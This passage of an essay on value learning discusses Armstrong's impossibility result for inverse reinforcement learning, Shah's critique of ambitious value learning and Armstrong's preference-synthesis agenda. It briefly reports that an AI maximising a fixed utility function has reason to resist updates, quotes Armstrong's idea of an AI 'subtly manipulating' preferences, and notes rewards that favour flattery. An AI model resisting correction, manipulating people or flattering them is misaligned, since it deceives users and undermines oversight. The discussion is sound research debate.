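The observer can even infer the opposite of what Anna wants. Suppose she chooses erratically and leans only slightly towards what she wants, so that she takes salad at 501 of 1,000 lunches. If a long queue at the salad counter, which the model leaves out, reduces this to 499, the observer infers that she prefers cake, and an AI that maximises the inferred reward serves cake every day. She may still strongly prefer salad, because her choices do not distinguish a weak preference from a strong one that she acts on erratically.

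The same example shows why comparing the numbers in two reward functions is a poor test of how similar they are, a problem that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also discusses. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for salad are almost equal, but the first favours serving salad and the second favours leaving it out.

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Joar Skalse wrote that IRL may be feasible if the error in the inferred reward is roughly proportional to the error in the mistake model. If it is not, "we should probably give up on IRL". His results with Abate point towards giving up, but he still thought the question worth pursuing because records of behaviour are far more plentiful than any other data on what people want. The results also concern what can happen when a model is slightly wrong, so they leave open whether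 a particular, carefully built model of Anna would fail.

### Why uncertainty does not help

An AI could consider several candidate utility functions and assign a probability to each. Shah objected that, once the AI had taken in all possible information, it would average the remaining candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and maximise the average, which is a single utility function with all the same problems as before.

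Suppose the AI assigns 60 per cent probability to the reading in which Anna wants salad (+1 for salad, −1 for cake) and 40 per cent to the flipped one. Salad then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and cake scores −0.2, so the AI serves salad every day. If the probabilities were reversed, it would serve cake every day. Since both readings predict the same lunches, the outcome depends on the probabilities the designers started with, which are one more assumption about Anna. Shah added that most researchers do not think uncertainty solves this problem and value it for other reasons.

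### How firm the verdict is

In a comment under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah said he would argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for", but he never called it impossible. He then corrected himself, saying he would be adding other people's posts, which argued for that claim or for weaker versions of it. Among them, Christiano called inferring what users want a particularly promising angle on AI safety, and Steinhardt and Evans thought IRL was a promising route overall.

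Shah also declined to rate the approaches still being developed, since it is hard to judge an unfinished idea from what its developers have written so far. These approaches included exact models of particular biases, psychological theories of what values are, and rules for reconciling what people say with what they do. Other researchers hoped to make a slightly wrong utility function tolerable by having the AI maximise it less hard. A quantilizer, for instance, chooses at random among the top few per cent of actions. At the end of the sequence, Shah asked readers to take his strong claims as impressions rather than beliefs, and guessed that many researchers would disagree.

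He was firmer about one version of the proposal, telling Perry it was "settled" that nobody should infer a utility function by IRL and then optimise it forever. His reason, which had little to do with mistake models, was that people have never had to think about many of the choices that advanced technology would bring. For example, if people could copy themselves as software, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election, and the result would be legitimate under a rule of one vote per person learned from present behaviour. Updating the function over time is also difficult, because an AI that maximises today's function has a reason to prevent the update. Shah left open some intermediate options, such as an AI that uses an inferred function only for a while and keeps checking with people.

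### Does a capable AI have to maximise a utility function?

When Shah began the bias experiment, he believed that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, so only the utility function was left to get right. By the time he spoke to Filan, he no longer believed this, for reasons given in the second part of the sequence.

The argument Shah had accepted starts from the idea that people cannot exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are, because it would find and remove any weakness before they could use it. Theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's are then supposed to show that an agent nobody can exploit must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Since even a slightly wrong utility function could be disastrous, designers would have to get it right.

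Shah replied that the conclusion is empty. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. The agent maximises that function, and even a pocket calculator maximises a function defined this way. Armstrong's fully rational pair is constructed similarly, with a reward function that rewards whatever Anna does. Because such a description fits all behaviour, we cannot use it to predict that a capable AI will pursue some goal at people's expense.

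None of this made Shah think that AI was safe. People will probably build systems that pursue goals, he said, and the familiar dangers apply to any AI that reasons by maximising a simple utility function. But if AI systems have goals because people build them that way, people could build something else, and he listed several options:

- A corrigible AI tries to do what people want at present and accepts their corrections.
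- A norm-following AI carries out a task within the rules that people observe among themselves.
- A collection of limited AI services could keep one another in check.
- Narrow value learning infers what people want in a limited domain, or their instrumental goals. An assistant of this kind might learn that Anna wants her rent paid on time, and warn her on the tenth that money is short, without any theory of her ideal life.

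He also argued that any system meant to produce good outcomes over the long term must keep using information about people as feedback. A system that learns a utility function once and then maximises it does not clearly do this.

The best objection in the comments is that even if someone can build a useful AI that does not pursue goals, others will still have an incentive to build one that does. The commenter thought this was the more pressing problem. Shah cannot easily dismiss it, because his own argument assumes that economic incentives will push AI beyond human performance. Skalse later gave a technical reason to take the objection seriously. He argued that imitation and similar methods depend on what people already know how to do, whereas a chess program that invents entirely new strategies needs something like reward maximisation. He therefore expected that people would one day tell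 an AI to optimise a reward function in a large, open-ended domain. This means that developers will pass over Shah's alternatives unless these perform about as well as systems that pursue goals, though it does not make ambitious value learning any easier.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Leading laboratories' current approaches are closer to Shah's alternatives than to ambitious value learning. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical safety approach, which Shah co-wrote, combines AI-assisted human oversight with monitoring and access controls in case a model is misaligned. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models explains in prose how a model should act and why. It prioritizes not undermining human oversight because current models may have flawed values. Neither approach depends on a complete utility function.

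Developers still learn reward functions, usually from people's judgements of a model's answers. One of Shah's co-authors on the bias experiment said in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, that the field began learning objectives from human feedback after finding them too hard to define. This method also has a mistake model. Skalse notes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that it treats people's judgements as a true record of what they want, apart from random noise. If the people giving feedback consistently prefer answers that flatter them, the learned reward will favour flattery.

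## Armstrong's plan to supply the missing assumptions, and Shah's response

In the comments under Shah's repost, Armstrong wrote that he had "got this big impossibility result" and now wanted to get around it. He was answering a reader who thought the result was less important than Armstrong made it sound. Armstrong had once hoped that Occam's razor would be enough, and the reader compared his reaction to trying 0 in an equation, finding that it fails, and concluding that the solution must be very hard to find. The comparison is partly fair, because the theorem proves that an observer needs assumptions but not that good ones are hard to find. Armstrong's reason for expecting a long job was instead that nobody had stated the "obvious" assumptions in enough detail for IRL to use them.

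### What a normative assumption does

Under a normative assumption, an AI treats some feature of a person as evidence of what that person values. Anna's lunches show how useful one such assumption can be. Her behaviour fits the sensible reading, that she wants salad but gives in to temptation, but it also fits four others: she never errs, she always errs, she is indifferent, or she loves cake and picks salad perversely.

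Suppose Anna regrets the cake every time, and the designers tell the AI to treat regret as evidence of a mistake. This rules out the readings in which she never errs, is indifferent, or loves cake, because none of them counts the cake as a mistake. It does not rule out the reading in which she always errs, because that reading does count the cake as a mistake. To rule that one out, the AI must also assume that the salad was not a mistake when Anna does not regret it.

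However, regret can mislead. Anna might regret the cake only because a colleague commented on her weight, and an AI that trusted her regret would keep her from a dessert she wants.

Another assumption is that people lie about their values in the same way they lie about facts. An observer can compare what Anna says about her income with her payslips, and may find that she is accurate with friends but exaggerates to her landlord. The AI then assumes that the same pattern holds for statements about what she wants, which nobody can check. If she tells a friend that she would rather have salad every day, whether or not there is cake, the AI believes her and can rule out all four false readings. This goes wrong if Anna is honest about facts but deceives herself about her wishes. She may know her exact salary, yet her parents' expectation that she buy a flat may have led her to say for years that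 she wants one.

### Why Armstrong wanted a theory

Designers could collect many such assumptions and use them to check one another. Armstrong (2018), in *Why we need a theory of human values*, argued that this works only while the different kinds of evidence agree. He imagined a town with two kinds of weather, bright sunshine and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature always change together there, so any one of them can stand in for the rest until the first rainy day. In everyday life, what people choose, say and regret mostly match too. But a powerful AI would put people in situations unlike everyday life, and Armstrong thought it should, since a world without absolute poverty would be one such situation. Once the different kinds of evidence disagree, choosing between them requires a definition of what they were all meant to measure.

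The methods also fail in ordinary situations. In 1919, some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose, which an observer could have mistaken for bad play. People misstate their values in courtrooms and go to horror films to be frightened. Most people can sense when to discount such evidence, but they cannot write down the rule and sometimes disagree about it. Designers who corrected each failure by their own judgement would soon have to correct their corrections. Armstrong later added that when the designers could think of no more problems, the remaining ones would probably be those they could not foresee.

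A commenter asked why indirect normativity would not do this job, by having idealised people in a good virtual environment work out what human values are. Armstrong replied that social pressure or the strange environment might warp them. The commenter answered that these people could look for such faults themselves. Armstrong thought that leaving some problems to wiser versions of ourselves was useful but not sufficient, because somebody must first decide who these people are and exactly what question they are trying to answer.

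### Research Agenda v0.9

In 2019 Armstrong published Research Agenda v0.9, his plan for building such a theory. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, interviewed him about it for a podcast, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The institute described the plan as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining what the AI finds. Armstrong's condensed version, *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, starts from theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, which people have by instinct but cannot easily spell out.

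The basic unit of Armstrong's plan is the partial preference, a comparison inside a person's mental model between two situations that differ in one respect. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person feels it. Armstrong called treating these comparisons as preferences a normative assumption, and wrote that "the universe does not compel us to do so". The assumption avoids the theorem because mental models are part of the brain's internal workings, so two people who would act alike in every situation could have different preferences.

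At any moment, Anna is thinking about very few of the things she cares about, so the AI has to consider what she would think if someone asked her. Armstrong allowed only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that she can answer without a long description, because a longer exchange could sway her or create preferences she did not have before. He also gave less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what she would want if plants were conscious.

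**Grounding the symbols.** The AI must also know what Anna's thoughts are about. Armstrong proposed that a pattern in her brain stands for her bank balance if someone who can read the pattern can predict the balance. But an observer who is free to define the patterns can contrive one that matches almost anything.

Armstrong sorted preferences into categories, separating those about the world from those about oneself. For example, he wants some humans to understand black holes, and separately wants to understand them himself. Another category is meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, such as "I want to be more generous".

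To combine the partial preferences, the AI groups similar ones and extends them to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft. The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Meta-preferences can raise or lower those weights.

Suppose Anna would rather spend Friday evening with her friends than alone, and would rather save her money than spend it. The first preference has a weight of 6 and the second a weight of 4. Her friends are going to a restaurant, so the two preferences conflict. The AI scores three possible evenings from 0 to 1 on each preference, multiplies each score by the preference's weight, and adds the results for each evening. Anna also has a meta-preference for keeping to her plans, which doubles the weight of saving to 8.

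| Evening | Company | Saving | Total before the meta-preference | Total after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant with friends | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cooking with friends at home | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Alone at home | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Cooking at home scores highest both times. Armstrong expected the sum to produce many such compromises, because people's preferences are rarely complete opposites. If her friends refuse to cook, the meta-preference decides the outcome, since an evening alone now scores higher than the restaurant. But a meta-preference does not automatically override other preferences. Armstrong wrote that a vague wish to conform to some formal standard, for example, need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

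The result depends on when the AI takes its measurements. At seven on a Friday evening, with her friends already at the table, Anna might give company a weight of 15, and the restaurant would again rank above an evening alone. Armstrong suggested averaging over a period. A short period gives momentary urges too much influence, while a long one leaves more room for her preferences to drift or for someone to manipulate them.

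The process is meant to correct false beliefs but not bad values. If a person wants to date someone only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI records the wish for happiness and respect, and would steer them away from the relationship if it would bring neither. But if a person is bigoted, their utility function will include that bigotry. The agenda also leaves open how to combine different people's functions.

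### Constructing values

Armstrong said that the AI would construct a person's utility function rather than discover it. Some moral theories hold that a true function already exists, but he thought none of them offers an effective way to find it, and that it would be highly dangerous to proceed as if one did. A commenter inferred that once designers have fixed the procedure and the model of the person, the AI has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that this was one of his reasons for calling the process synthesis.

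This also answers an objection to his proof. A critic commenting on his post *Is my result wrong?* argued that the mathematics never connects values to anything observable, so no evidence could show that people do not value making as many paperclips as possible. The agenda makes that connection by defining preferences as comparisons in mental models.

If the function is constructed, designers have to choose among many ways of building it. Armstrong therefore aimed for one that was "adequate, rather than elegant", and hoped that all the reasonable choices would avoid disaster. As one safeguard, the sum includes very general preferences. A strong preference against killing everyone, for instance, would count against any combination of smaller preferences that favoured doing so. As another safeguard, people could check the finished function against a few criteria of their own.

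Armstrong thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that this route could lead to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large conceptual ones. He added that the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who in the 1950s planned to make great progress on AI in a single summer, could have said the same.

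### Objections to the agenda

The full procedure would involve millions of preferences that nobody has ever expressed, so a real AI could only approximate it. Armstrong argued that even a poor approximation would avoid terrible outcomes, such as an AI ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He wrote that people can see this is not what they want, so a very intelligent AI could see it too.

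A commenter asked how designers would tell an AI to follow the idealised procedure, and how they could be confident that the procedure captures what people care about. Armstrong answered the first question by saying that designers would give the AI the grounding of the symbols, the definition of the goal and a list of valid ways to approximate it. For the second, he pointed to the rest of the agenda, especially the safeguards against disaster. He said that both points needed more research. His second answer is weaker because people could recognise a function that leads to total loneliness as a failure, but might not notice one that is slightly wrong about what makes friendship valuable.

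Wei Dai questioned Armstrong's claim that standard machine learning could already extend partial preferences to new situations. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he does not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He said people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, so researchers should first try to understand what that involves. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this, and replied that the problem belonged under symbol grounding. Reclassifying the problem does not solve it, because Armstrong's method of grounding relies on associations that hold in normal human experience, and Dai's question is about minds outside that experience.

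Once the function exists, Anna may reject it simply because an AI is telling her what she really prefers. Armstrong admitted that it was unclear what should happen then, but suggested involving her in constructing the function. He added that if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might even want the AI to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it. A commenter asked why people should not be free to change the function instead, and warned that they would rebel more if they discovered the manipulation.

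The most influential criticism came from Charlie Steiner, who said he was extremely sympathetic to the general approach. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Steiner objected that the plan relies on many hand-designed parts, whereas machine learning tends to do best with large, general models and a lot of computing power. He also objected that nobody knows how to make an AI represent the world as people do, or even what that would mean for an AI more intelligent than people. Armstrong had partly addressed the first objection in the agenda, where he wanted to fix by hand only the distinctions that seemed crucial, such as that between preferences about the world and about oneself, and leave the others to the process.

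### What Shah made of it

Shah had expressed doubt about the approach in 2018, when Armstrong proposed that an AI could learn the models people use to understand each other. Shah thought this could teach an AI what most people agree on, but was very unlikely to yield human values in full, because an AI that copies human models would understand people no better than people do.

In *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues* (December 2018), Shah's newsletter summarised Armstrong's argument that a theory of values is needed because different methods of learning values will give different answers as an AI changes the world. In a separate opinion, Shah strongly agreed that designers should not mix such methods to infer a fixed set of preferences for an AI to optimise over the long term. But he suspected that a theory would have the same flaw, because people would develop it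 in present conditions and it would not account for later changes. He conceded that this was hard to judge before the theory existed. His own solution was to build equally useful AI that does not pursue a utility function over the long term.

In July 2019, the Alignment Newsletter summarised Armstrong's agenda as a proposal to learn an adequate representation of values, and distinguished this from ambitious value learning. The distinction is doubtful because Armstrong, though he gave up on finding a perfect function, still wanted an explicit one that a far more capable AI could maximise.

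Shah agreed with both of Steiner's criticisms, especially the one about hand-designed parts. He also thought that finding a utility function an AI can safely optimise is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for alignment. Armstrong mentions in the agenda that an early reader said it would have to solve at least five major open problems in philosophy, precisely enough to write the answers in code. Shah preferred approaches that seemed more tractable, but he praised Armstrong for collecting important problems in one place and aiming directly at a full solution.

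Armstrong had answered the reader's remark in the agenda. If AI comes to determine most of humanity's future, he wrote, its behaviour will embody some answer to each of these problems, even if nobody has written one down. People can delay this for a time by using AI as a tool under their own judgement, but that judgement becomes less reliable in less familiar situations. This is a good reason to study the problems, but it does not show that anyone must solve them before building the AI.

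Two weeks before the issue that covered Armstrong's agenda, Shah had said he wanted instead an AI that would start with an adequate understanding of people's preferences and keep learning while it acted on what it knew. Armstrong also asked only for adequacy, but he wanted the result to be stable. He expected human preferences to become fixed in the near future anyway, and thought it safer to choose a stable synthesis than to let them drift until they settled. If he was wrong about that, a function fitted to Anna at one time would have the flaw that Shah suspected.

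Shah returned to the question in 2020, in a comment on Worley (2020), *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*. He said he had roughly the same opinion of it as of Armstrong's theory post. He strongly agreed that researchers are confused about human values, but wrote, "I don't see an understanding of human values as necessary for value alignment." His reason was that his friends are also confused about human values, yet he considers them more or less aligned with him, and he thought that a superintelligent AI like them would be broadly fine. This goes further than his 2018 opinion, in which he doubted that a theory would stay accurate but did not say whether anyone needed one.

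Worley replied that friends seem aligned partly because they have little power, and that a far more capable friend who was slightly wrong about what is good could do great harm. Shah did not share that intuition. He said he judges his friends by much more than their behaviour, including what he knows about how humans work in general. With an AI, he would want to know what its training rewards, and to question it early in training, while people can still understand it. Worley took this as support for Armstrong's theorem, since Shah was also relying on assumptions that behaviour cannot supply. That seems right, but Shah's assumptions help people judge whether an AI is trying to help them, which does not require a complete account of what they value.

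### Armstrong's turn to concept extrapolation

Armstrong doubted that the alternatives could work without some knowledge of human values. He had suggested in the agenda that a corrigible AI, or one that avoids large side effects, would need at least a simplified version of a person's utility function. An AI that pays Anna's rent changes her bank balance and her landlord's, and it cannot tell which changes are harmful side effects without knowing something about what people care about. By 2021, he was arguing more generally that researchers cannot define alignment first and add human values later. Shah's proposal also gives the AI some understanding of preferences from the start, so the two men differed mainly over how much of that understanding the AI needs and when it needs it.

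By the time of his interview with Filan (2022), *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong was working on how an AI should extend a concept beyond the examples it learned from. Suppose designers who want a world with happy people show an AI videos of happy people. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy or that it should produce more such videos, and the videos fit the second conclusion better. Aligned AI, the company Armstrong co-founded, wanted an AI that would still think of the first conclusion and pursue both goals.

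This addresses the problem of the town with two kinds of weather, where signs that always occurred together stop doing so in new conditions. It works less well for the problem in Armstrong's proof. An AI could consider both readings of Anna's behaviour, that she wants salad and that she loves cake, but it would still need an assumption, such as the one about regret, to choose between them.
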